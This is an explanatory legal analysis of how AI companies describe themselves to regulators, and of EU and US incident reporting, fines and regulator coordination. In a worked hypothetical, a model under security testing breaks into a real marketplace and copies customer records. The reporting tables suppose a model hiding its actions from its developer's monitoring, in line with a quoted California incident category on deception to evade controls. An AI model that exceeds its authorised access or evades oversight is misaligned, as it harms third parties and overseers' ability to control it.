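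In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. She accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as a missing age check, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed this distinction.

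Character Technologies did not base its motion to dismiss on Section 230, the US law that generally protects online services from liability for other people's content. OpenAI did not rely on it either when the radio host Mark Walters sued over a false ChatGPT statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won in a Georgia court in May 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds, partly because its warnings about errors meant a reasonable reader would not have taken the reply as fact.

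The companies had reasons to avoid a Section 230 defence. The two legislators who wrote the provision have said that it does not cover text a chatbot composes, and losing could set a precedent against the whole industry. A chatbot company that wins constitutional protection for its replies as its own speech may also lose the Section 230 argument that they are someone else's. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that a platform's algorithmic recommendations were its own expression and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them.

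This restraint ended in November 2025, when OpenAI included Section 230 among its defences to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The claims in this case were far more serious than a single false statement, and a defence that would end a case early is worth more when the potential damages are high.

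### When two descriptions really contradict each other

Two descriptions contradict each other only if they cannot both be true of the same function at the same time. Many descriptions that seem contradictory do not meet this condition. Google's description of itself as a search engine was accurate for the links on its results page but wrong for the summary above them. Judge Conway could apply the legal labels "speech" and "product" to the same app by separating its design from what the chatbots expressed.

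OpenAI's descriptions of ChatGPT as a search engine come closer to a contradiction. In its DSA reports, OpenAI counts only users of the search function, which implies that the rest of ChatGPT is something else. In Munich, it asked for a standard like the one for search engines, although the replies in question involved no search. These positions are compatible, because OpenAI can count search users separately and still argue that ordinary chat should be treated like search. They would conflict if OpenAI left ordinary chat out of its first DSA risk assessment because it was not search, while asking the appeal court to treat it like search.

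Factual claims are harder to reconcile than legal labels. OpenAI told the Munich court that its models did not store the lyrics. It also said that current research offered no way to make a model unlearn a particular text. Both statements can be true if training leaves traces too diffuse to isolate. But if a company told a data protection authority the same two things about someone's personal data, that person would learn both that the model held nothing to delete and that deletion was impossible. The court did not need to settle how memorisation works, because the models reliably reproduced the lyrics in response to simple questions.

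OpenAI's claim in Munich to be a research organisation looks odd beside its plan to sell shares. PitchBook (2026) reports that OpenAI filed for a stock market listing on 8 June 2026, about eight months after the Munich hearing. OpenAI reorganised itself in between, so the claim and the filing describe the group at different times. OpenAI would find the claim much harder to repeat now, because a company that reinvests all its profits in research has little to offer shareholders.

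### What an issuer tells investors about safety

A company that issues securities must describe its business and main risks in a registration statement, known in the United States as Form S-1. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June 2026. Investors can sue over material errors or omissions in the final version. American law protects many company forecasts from such suits, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering.

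Under these rules, a company can attract buyers by showing fast progress, but it may have to compensate them later if it fails to disclose a serious danger. In a model safety report, however, the company has an incentive not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, because doing so can bring new duties and delay a release.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up. In its amended S-1, filed in November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

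Five days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, also from November 2026, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

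Anthropic and METR agree on more than this suggests, and both describe fast progress. Anthropic did not tell investors that the threshold had yet to be reached, and its policy applies in full whether the company relies on observation or expectation. The filing also came about three months after the risk report, so any change of position could reflect new evidence.

METR and Anthropic differ over what the evidence already shows. METR bases its estimate on past progress, while Anthropic says that its conclusion does not rest on observations of its current models. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a company's "overall rate of progress" is also partly observed. METR's measure covers well-specified tasks, where progress may be faster than in research as a whole. The two documents therefore do not prove that Anthropic gave investors and safety readers incompatible accounts. METR's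 criticism of the August report is more serious, because it concerns how Anthropic described its own progress to people who rely on the report to judge danger.

Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publication could speed up other developers. That may be a good safety reason, but an investor comparing the filing with METR's assessment has to take one side's word. METR saw more than the public did, but it has no authority to order a correction. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can demand changes to a filing, but it reviews whether investors have the information they need and does not supervise model safety.

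### Rules against taking contradictory positions

Under the doctrine of judicial estoppel, American courts can stop a party from contradicting a position it has already won with. In *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), the Supreme Court barred New Hampshire from claiming a whole harbour after it agreed, in an earlier case, to a boundary along the middle of the river. The doctrine normally requires that the two positions clearly conflict, that a court accepted the earlier one, and that the party would gain an unfair advantage from the change. Courts have discretion over whether to apply it.

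Statements to regulators seldom meet these conditions. A company that reports its number of search users to the European Commission has not persuaded a court to accept its position. If a court rejects the company's description of itself, as the Munich court rejected OpenAI's, the company has no earlier success that could bind it. A corporate group can also make statements through different subsidiaries, and an opponent would first have to show that one company's position binds another.

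Another Supreme Court case, *Cleveland v. Policy Management Systems* (1999), is closer to the situation of an AI company under several laws. A woman had claimed disability benefits, saying she could not work, and then sued her former employer, saying she could have worked with some adjustments. The court did not automatically bar her lawsuit, because the two laws applied different tests, but it required her to explain the apparent contradiction. Regulators could reasonably ask the same of an AI company. If the firm calls its chatbot a search engine in one file and a writing tool in another, it should be able to state which function each description covers.

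German civil law deals with contradictory conduct under the duty of good faith in section 242 of the Civil Code. Changing position is not in itself forbidden, but it becomes abusive mainly when the other side has reasonably relied on the earlier position. A regulator that never heard of that position cannot have relied on it. In GEMA's case against OpenAI, OpenAI invoked section 242, arguing that GEMA was suing only to force through an improper licensing model. LG München I accepted that the rule could apply to copyright claims but found no abuse, because a collecting society has a legitimate interest in stopping unlicensed use as well as in selling licences.

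Under the AI Act, a company that gives national authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is €15 million or 3 percent for a provider of a general-purpose model that misleads the Commission. The DSA also allows fines of up to 1 percent. The GDPR has no separate fine for a misleading answer, but a company can be fined for failing to cooperate with the authority.

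The Commission has used a power of this kind under merger law. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it had no reliable way to match users of the two services automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million but left the merger approval in place.

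The case was unusually clear because Facebook had made a statement of fact in reply to the authority that later punished it, and WhatsApp's public announcement exposed the contradiction. Such contradictions are harder to detect when two regulators each have only one of the conflicting statements, and the AI Omnibus's limits on sharing evidence between DSA and AI Act cases make comparison harder still. If the disputed statement is a legal label such as "host" or "processor", the company can also say that it was making a legal argument, which it is entitled to do.

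California's frontier AI law avoids part of this problem because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk regardless of who receives them. The state's attorney general could in principle compare a developer's safety report with its S-1. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The ban covers only catastrophic risk, so it would not apply to a company that gave two authorities different accounts of who is responsible for a chatbot's reply to a despairing user.

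## One incident, several reports and several fines

After a safety incident, a company has a few days, sometimes only hours, to work out which of its legal roles require it to report. The laws differ on the deadline, who must receive the report and what counts as an incident.

Suppose the example company runs a security test on a general-purpose model that it already sells in the EU. The staff intend the model to attack a simulated business. But the model has internet access, enters the system of a real Dutch online marketplace and copies 40,000 customer records into the company's test logs. Nobody is hurt, and the marketplace's website keeps working. The staff find the records on Monday morning and phone the marketplace on Wednesday morning. Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed similar break-ins in 2026.

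| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Does it cover the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Controller of the data | Data protection authority | 72 hours after learning of the breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Yes for the marketplace; unsettled for the AI company |
| AI Act, systems | Provider of a high-risk system | AI Office or national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | No |
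| AI Act, models | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Probably |
| NIS2 | Companies in listed sectors | National cybersecurity authority or response team | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report after a month | Probably for the marketplace; doubtful for the AI company |
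| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of software or connected devices | National response team and the EU cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Perhaps for the maker of the marketplace's software |
| California | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably not |
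| US securities rules | Listed company | The public, through a filing | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | Not normally for the AI company |

The DSA imposes no general duty to report incidents. A hosting service must alert the police if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but the theft of customer records does not meet that test.

### The GDPR: the victim reports

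The GDPR requires the data controller, here the marketplace, to report the breach within 72 hours of learning of it. The marketplace learns of it on Wednesday, so its report is due by Saturday morning. It must also inform its customers if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

The AI company has known since Monday, but the GDPR does not expressly require it to warn the marketplace. A processor must alert its customer to a breach without undue delay, but the AI company was not handling these records on the marketplace's behalf. If it knowingly keeps the copies, for instance to investigate, it probably becomes their controller and needs a lawful basis. It is unsettled whether the company must also report the original copying to an authority.

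The GDPR may not apply to the company that ran the test, which in the example group is the California parent that trains the model. The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour, and accidentally copying strangers' records is neither. An authority could argue that the GDPR does apply because the test was part of the activities of the Irish subsidiary, which sells the model in Europe.

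CENTR (2026), an association of national internet domain registries, points out that a company from outside the EU may have to report in several member states, while an EU company typically reports to the authorities of one. If the marketplace has customers in Britain, it may also have to notify the ICO, because the UK kept the 72-hour rule.

### The AI Act: one duty for systems, another for models

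Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the European Parliament and Council postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so until December 2027 no system legally has that status and no provider has to report under Article 73. The exemption for high-risk systems already on the market supports this reading, because it also depends on the postponed date.

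Even after 2027, a general chatbot that broke into a marketplace would not normally be a high-risk system.

Once Article 73 takes effect, the country where the harm occurred may not be the first to learn of it. A provider under national supervision reports to the authority of the member state where the incident happened. Under the new Article 75(1a), a provider that the AI Office supervises reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated. If a high-risk system harmed someone in the Netherlands and the provider's representative was in Ireland, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority. It could also inform the Dutch authority, but Article 75(1a) does not require it to.

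The duty for models already has practical effect. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The act gives no number of days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Companies sign this code voluntarily, and the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. The first report is due within:

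- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights

The signatory then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In the worked case, a signatory would have until Saturday. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, which declined to in 2025, must judge for itself how much delay is "undue".

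The code and the act do not match exactly. The act's definition of a serious incident, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and the infringement of duties under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights". It does not list cybersecurity breaches, so a company that has not signed the code could argue that the break-in is a serious incident only if someone infringed the GDPR. That depends on the unsettled questions of who the controller was and whether the GDPR applied.

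If the model had not yet been released, the company could also cite Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a simulated environment, to check that it meets the act's requirements. A simulation that reaches the internet by mistake does not fit that definition well. On a literal reading, an unreleased model could break into a real company without anyone having to tell the AI Office. The argument is weaker for signatories, because the code covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release.

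### Cybersecurity law

NIS2, an EU directive that member states implement through national law, covers sectors including online marketplaces, cloud services and online search engines. If the incident is significant, the Dutch marketplace will therefore probably have to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later.

The AI company may also come under NIS2, because its chatbot searches the web and its API may count as a cloud service. But a company has to report an incident under NIS2 only if it significantly affects the provision of the company's own services. The AI company's services ran normally throughout the break-in, so it probably has nothing to report under that law.

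Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain security problems, including vulnerabilities that someone is actively exploiting. If the model entered through a flaw in commercial software, its maker might have to report the flaw within 24 hours of learning of the break-in. But the act defines active exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", and its recitals exempt flaws found in good-faith testing. Neither description fits, because the AI company had no malicious intent and the marketplace never agreed to a test.

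### American rules

California's frontier AI law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident
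- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The copying of 40,000 customer records is none of these. New York has a shorter deadline, but its definition closely follows California's, so the break-in would not be reportable there either.

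Under US securities rules, a listed company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and may not unreasonably delay that decision. The rule covers only incidents that endanger the company's own information systems or the data in them. The break-in came from the AI company's systems rather than targeting them, so the rule would normally not apply to it. If lawsuits or investigations later made the event important to investors, the company would have to disclose it in its regular reports or its prospectus.

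### How the definitions miss different events

Small changes to the facts change which authority learns of an incident. The next table shows what the AI company itself would have to report, assuming it has signed the Code of Practice.

| Event | AI Office | California | Data protection authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies the marketplace's records | Yes, within 5 days | No | Unsettled |
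| The model breaks into a hospital's system and a delay in treatment seriously injures a patient | Yes, within 5 days, or 2 if the disruption is serious and irreversible | Probably, as loss of control that causes injury | Unsettled; the hospital reports any breach of patient data |
| The model hides its actions from the company's monitoring, and nobody outside is affected | Probably not as an incident | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No |
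| A despairing user seriously harms himself after weeks of conversation with the chatbot | Yes, within 15 days, if the company finds it reasonably likely that the model contributed | Probably not | No |

California would learn of the model that deceives its developer. The AI Office probably would not, although a signatory might have to update its safety documentation. The case of the despairing user would reach the AI Office but probably not California. European reporting duties mostly begin once harm has occurred, while California's fourth category includes a warning sign that comes before any harm. Neither list is plainly better, but an official who received only one set of reports would have a distorted idea of what had gone wrong at the company.

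Some reporting deadlines also depend on what the company chooses to find out. In the case of the despairing user, the deadline starts only once the company knows the model was involved. A company that does not check its logs for signs of distress, perhaps for the data protection reasons discussed earlier, will seldom learn this.

### The proposed single reporting point

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single portal for reporting incidents as part of the Digital Omnibus, a separate proposal from the AI Omnibus. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run the portal, which would forward each company's report to the right authorities. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* sums up the principle as "report once, share many".

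Slides on the Council of the EU's website list the laws the portal would serve: NIS2, the GDPR, and EU laws on digital resilience in finance, critical infrastructure and electronic identity. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* also includes the Cyber Resilience Act among the affected laws. The slides do not list the AI Act, so in the worked case the portal would have combined the marketplace's two reports but left the AI company's report to the AI Office separate. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European association, asked legislators to add the AI Act and to agree a single template and consistent deadlines.

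A shared portal would not by itself align the reporting deadlines. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the proposal changes only the channel for NIS2 reports and keeps their triggers, content and timetable. It would change the GDPR more. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* explains that a controller would have to notify only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. If the marketplace's records contained only names and email addresses, it might then have nothing to report to the data protection authority.

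According to an estimate in the slides, companies under NIS2 would save about €41.5 million a year if the portal halved reporting costs. That is an average of about €260 for each of the 160,000 companies in the calculation. The saving would be far larger for a company that reports in many countries.

Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several governments opposed the plan, citing the complexity of an EU portal and its risks for national security. Germany told the other governments that it had worked out a common position with France, Italy and the Netherlands, according to the comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026).

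CENTR added that a single EU portal would be an attractive target for attackers. It also argued that the portal would mainly benefit companies from outside the EU, since most European companies already report in only one country. CENTR's members have established relations with their national authorities, so they have an interest in keeping reports national. But CENTR conceded that national portals would not fix the inconsistent deadlines.

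The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They rejected the EU-level portal in favour of an entry point in each country, with some common rules on notification and on cross-border incidents, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that there would also be an EU-level information point.

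The European Parliament has not agreed a position. In July CENTR thought the Parliament was leaning towards the Commission's version. In early December *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament had paused its talks after a split within the EPP, its largest political group. The Parliament cannot begin negotiations with the member states until it settles its position. Under the Commission's plan, ENISA would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to build the portal, according to slides published by the Council of the EU. Even if the law took effect in mid-2027 and kept the portal, companies might have to wait until the end of 2028 to use it.

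### What the fines could add up to

The main EU laws cap fines at a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The AI Act, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act also set fixed maximum amounts that apply when they are higher, but for a large company the percentage gives the higher cap. The amounts below are for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

| Law | Type of breach | Cap | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
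| AI Act | Prohibited practice, such as marketing a nudification tool | 7% | €700 million |
| AI Act | Most other duties, including those for general-purpose models | 3% | €300 million |
| GDPR | Basic principles, lawful basis and people's rights | 4% | €400 million |
| GDPR | Security of data and reporting of breaches | 2% | €200 million |
| DSA | Any of the main duties | 6% | €600 million |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Main security and reporting duties | 2.5% | €250 million |

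For the break-in, the maximum fines are €400 million under the GDPR, if it applies, and €300 million under the AI Act's rules for models. The two GDPR rows cannot be added together, because the total fine for linked uses of data may not exceed the maximum for the most serious breach. The company could therefore be fined up to €700 million, or 7 percent of its turnover. If sexualised images appeared on a very large platform owned by the AI company, the top rates of the AI Act, the GDPR and the DSA could all apply, for a combined maximum of 17 percent of turnover, or €1.7 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about 0.01 percent of the company's turnover.

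The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties to make a company it supervises comply with its orders. These can reach 5 percent of average daily turnover, which in this case is about €1.4 million a day. The AI Omnibus lets the Office recover its supervision and enforcement costs from a company that has broken the rules.

Fines are usually far below the caps. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, including the €40 million for obstructing researchers. In draft guidelines from September 2026, the EDPB set out five steps for deciding whether to impose a fine at all. The authority first checks that the law provides for a fine, that the breached rule binds the company, and that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It then weighs aggravating and mitigating factors, with a strong presumption in favour of a fine unless the infringement is minor. Finally,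 it considers whether a fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

In the worked case, the AI company would probably contest the second step, because it may not have been a controller or even subject to the GDPR. Negligence would be easier to show, since its own staff tested the hacking skills of a model that had internet access.

### The rule against double punishment

Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects people and companies from being tried or punished twice in criminal proceedings for the same offence, a rule known as *ne bis in idem*. The CJEU also applies it to administrative fines severe enough to count as criminal punishment, as most of the fines above would be. Two of the court's judgments, both given on 22 March 2022, determine how far the rule protects a company supervised by several regulators.

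The first, *bpost* (C-117/20), concerned the Belgian postal company's discounts for bulk mail. In 2011 the postal regulator fined bpost €2.3 million for discrimination, but a court later annulled the fine. In 2012 the competition authority fined bpost €37.4 million for abusing its market power through the same discounts, after taking the regulator's fine into account. The CJEU held that the rule applies whenever the facts are identical, even if the two laws protect different interests. The rule can also apply after an acquittal, so the annulment did not remove bpost's protection.

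The court then allowed exceptions in which two authorities may punish the same conduct. They must pursue complementary aims under clear rules that let a company foresee both proceedings. They must also coordinate, keep the two proceedings close together in time, and make sure the combined penalties match the seriousness of the conduct.

In *Nordzucker* (C-151/20), the German competition authority had fined the sugar producer Südzucker €195.5 million for a cartel. The Austrian authority then sought a penalty for the cartel's effects in Austria, relying partly on a telephone call that the German decision also mentioned. The CJEU held that two authorities cannot use the exception if they enforce the same competition rules for the same purpose. Whether the facts were identical depended on whether the German fine had already punished the effects in Austria.

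A data protection authority and the AI Office enforce laws with different aims, so under *bpost* both can fine the AI company for the break-in if they coordinate. The AI Act expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected, which makes the two proceedings foreseeable. But two data protection authorities enforce the same law, so under *Nordzucker* the Dutch authority could not punish the company again for conduct that an Irish fine already covered. If the group has no EU headquarters that makes the relevant decisions, several authorities could each fine it for the harm to their own residents, and those harms might count as different facts.

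The protection has other limits. It covers only the same legal person, so the AI Office could fine the Californian parent as provider while the Irish authority fined the subsidiary as controller. Reporting late to two authorities is probably also two separate failures, even when both reports concern the same break-in.

An authority's fine can be overturned if authorities coordinate poorly. In *Volkswagen Group Italia* (C-27/22, 2023), the Italian consumer authority had fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 over its manipulated diesel emissions. In 2018 German prosecutors fined it €1 billion, and Volkswagen paid without a challenge, so the German decision became final first. The CJEU held that the Italian fine could not stand if the facts were the same and the conditions for an exception were not met. The same rule would apply if the smaller fine became final first, so a company facing several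 uncoordinated investigations may have a reason to settle first with the authority that seeks the lowest fine.

### Counting earlier fines

Recital 32 of the AI Omnibus is meant to secure the coordination that *bpost* requires. According to the European Parliament and Council, the authorities that enforce the AI Act and the DSA should exchange views regularly and take into account fines that the same provider has received for the same conduct under other EU or national rules, so that the total stays proportionate to the seriousness of the infringements. Recital 15 covers the overlap between the ban on sexual images and criminal law, where member states must respect the rule against double punishment.

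Article 99 of the AI Act similarly requires an authority that sets a fine to consider whether other authorities have already fined the same operator for breaches that result from the same activity. The AI Omnibus extends that article to the AI Office when it supervises AI systems. Article 101, which covers fines for general-purpose models, mentions proportionality but not earlier fines. The break-in falls mainly under the rules for models, so the company would have to rely on proportionality and the recital.

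An authority can take an earlier fine into account without subtracting it from its own. If the Irish authority had already fined the company €100 million over the copied records, the AI Office could reduce its own fine by that amount, by less or not at all, provided it considered the total. The recital's instruction applies to authorities under the AI Act and the DSA, so a data protection authority that decided last would have to rely on the GDPR, which lets it consider any mitigating factor.

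The recital covers only fines imposed "through a final decision", so a company that appeals its first fine delays the point at which other authorities should take that fine into account. If the AI Office decides while the appeal is pending, it may set its own fine without considering the first, and the company may end up paying both in full.

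## How regulators of AI firms divide the work and consult each other

Authorities can consider each other's fines only if they know about each other's cases. The EU reduces this problem by putting one authority in sole charge of a firm under a particular law, and it expects authorities under different laws to consult each other. Britain relies on voluntary cooperation between regulators. In the United States, no authority has general oversight of an AI company's safety.

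### Which AI systems the AI Office supervises

The Commission already had sole responsibility for enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council rewrote Article 75 to also give the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for many AI systems. The AI Office supervises a system if one provider, or companies in one undertaking, developed both the system and the model it runs on. It also supervises any system that is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine.

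The same-developer rule has exceptions, such as AI in medical devices and other products under EU safety laws, which specialist national authorities already supervise. Another exception is systems for the administration of justice.

These exceptions do not apply to the platform rule. Suppose the example company adds a symptom checker that legally counts as a medical device to its chatbot. Before the Commission designates the chatbot under the DSA, a national authority checks whether the device complies with the AI Act. After designation, the AI Office checks this, although the national authority still enforces medical device law. The recitals justify the platform rule by the reach of these services but do not explain why a designated service should lose its specialist supervisor.

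The AI Office's exclusive role covers the provider of a system. It covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking.

| Situation | Who supervises under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The company sells a chatbot built on its own model | AI Office |
| The company uses that chatbot to answer its own customers | AI Office |
| A hospital uses the chatbot to draft letters to patients | AI Office for the company, national authority for the hospital |
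| A bank builds a credit-scoring tool on the company's model | AI Office for the model, national authority (usually the financial supervisor) for the tool |
| An unrelated social network, designated under the DSA, builds the model into its service | AI Office for both the model and the system |

The AI Office can demand documents, order a company to provide access to a system and explain it, and have a system withdrawn. It can also inspect business premises, but only those in the EU. If a company has an office in Dublin but its model's developers work in California, officials can search the Dublin office and question the staff there, but they depend on the company's answers for anything held only in California.

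National authorities must help the AI Office with inspections and may investigate on its behalf if it asks. The AI Office must notify a country's authority before restricting or withdrawing a system there.

The amended act also requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but it sets no staff number and leaves the decision to the ordinary budget procedure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by MEPs and researchers. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

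By then the Commission had already sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### When a national authority suspects a firm it does not supervise

Suppose Dutch officials find that the example company's chatbot still turns photographs of real people into nude images. They cannot fine the company under the AI Act, because it developed both the chatbot and its model, but they can send the AI Office a reasoned request through the Dutch single point of contact. The request must name the company, describe the facts, cite the provisions it allegedly breached, and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for suspecting a breach.

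The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months it must say whether it will use its powers and, if not, explain why. If it opens a case, it must periodically inform the Dutch authorities of major developments and tell them the outcome.

The AI Office has four months to answer but no deadline for finishing an investigation, and Article 75 gives the Dutch authorities no way to challenge a refusal. They would have to wait while people in the Netherlands remained exposed, unless another law gave a Dutch authority power to act. Article 75a also lets a national authority that merely "has reason to suspect" a breach make a less formal request for the AI Office to assess the matter. That provision mentions no deadline, so an authority that wants an answer by a set date should use the fuller request.

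Supervision by a single office benefits safety as well as the company. The office can build up knowledge of a model and see complaints from all 27 member states together. A company also cannot escape a strict authority by moving to a member state with a more lenient one, as it still can under data protection law.

### One Commission, several laws

ChatGPT now falls under both of the AI Office's rules, because OpenAI develops the model and the Commission has designated the search service. The Commission also enforces the DSA against ChatGPT, in cooperation with Coimisiún na Meán in Ireland (Law Society Gazette, *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is no longer far-fetched that the Commission will designate OpenAI as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), because that law covers search engines. OpenAI would still have to meet the DMA's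 thresholds, which they expect to be harder to meet than the DSA's.

Having one institution enforce both the DSA and the AI Act should make conflicting orders less likely. A designated service's DSA risk assessment is the "first point of entry", and the officials who read it may ask the AI Office whether the company's system is prohibited by the AI Act. Such consultation would be much harder to coordinate if national media regulators enforced the DSA against ChatGPT and 27 other authorities enforced the AI Act.

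The drawback is that enforcement depends on one institution. If the Commission is slow, no other authority can act against the company under the AI Act. Under the DSA, the authority in the company's home country can still enforce the general duties as long as the Commission has not opened a case on the same breach. The Commission is also a political body that negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the largest AI companies are based. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to be completely independent of government, but the AI Act contains no comparable guarantee for the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

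### Limits on reusing information

Even within the Commission, officials may not freely move evidence from one case to another. Under Article 75a(8) of the AI Act, the AI Office may use information it collects with its powers over AI systems "only for the purpose of this Regulation". Under Recital 32, noted earlier, officials may reuse information between DSA and AI Act cases only if the company agrees.

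Article 75a(8) is binding and has no exception for consent, while the recital only guides interpretation and assumes that consent is enough. The article is also narrower, because it covers only information collected under Article 75a. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are in other articles, so the recital's restriction would cover what a company says about its model in reply to a request under those articles, but Article 75a(8) would not.

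There is good reason to restrict the reuse of information that a company was compelled to provide. The authority must state why it wants the information, and the company prepares its defence with that purpose in mind. The stated purpose would mean little if the answer could then serve any other investigation. But making reuse depend on consent produces a bias, because a company will readily agree when a file shows careful work and has strong reason to refuse when it shows a breach.

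Competition law suggests that the restriction is less severe than it looks. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the CJEU interpreted a similar rule to mean that the Commission could not use documents from one antitrust investigation as evidence in another, but could open a new investigation to verify what it had happened to learn. If the courts read the AI Act in the same way, a DSA official could tell the AI Office that there was something to look for, and the AI Office could request the documents itself. This would take time and give the company warning.

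Under Article 77 of the AI Act, national authorities that enforce fundamental rights, including data protection authorities and equality bodies, can obtain documents created under the Act if they need them for their work. They now ask the market surveillance authority, which must reply without undue delay and, if necessary, get the documents from the company. The AI Omnibus also requires the authorities to assist each other, including by exchanging information where enforcing the AI Act or fundamental rights law requires it.

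When the AI Office holds the file, it is unclear how this fits with Article 75a(8). The Office has the responsibilities of a market surveillance authority, which suggests that it must share what it holds, but it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. One way to reconcile the provisions is to let a data protection authority have the technical documentation that every provider of a high-risk system must keep, but not a company's answers to the AI Office's questions. Most providers of ordinary chatbots, however, have no such technical documentation to share.

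### Data protection and the lead authority

Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment leads the supervision of its cross-border uses of data. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the EDPB makes a binding decision. The Dutch data protection authority therefore has more influence over a case led by the Irish authority than the Dutch market surveillance authority has over the AI Office, which only has to consider its request.

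A fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 led Italy's authority, the Garante, to open an investigation on its own initiative, at a time when OpenAI had no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead supervisor (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). In February 2024, while the investigation was still running, OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users, so the Irish Data Protection Commission became its lead supervisor.

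In November 2024, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a public information campaign. It considered itself still competent to rule on infringements that had ended before OpenAI established itself in Ireland, and it passed the file to the Irish regulator for any that were continuing.

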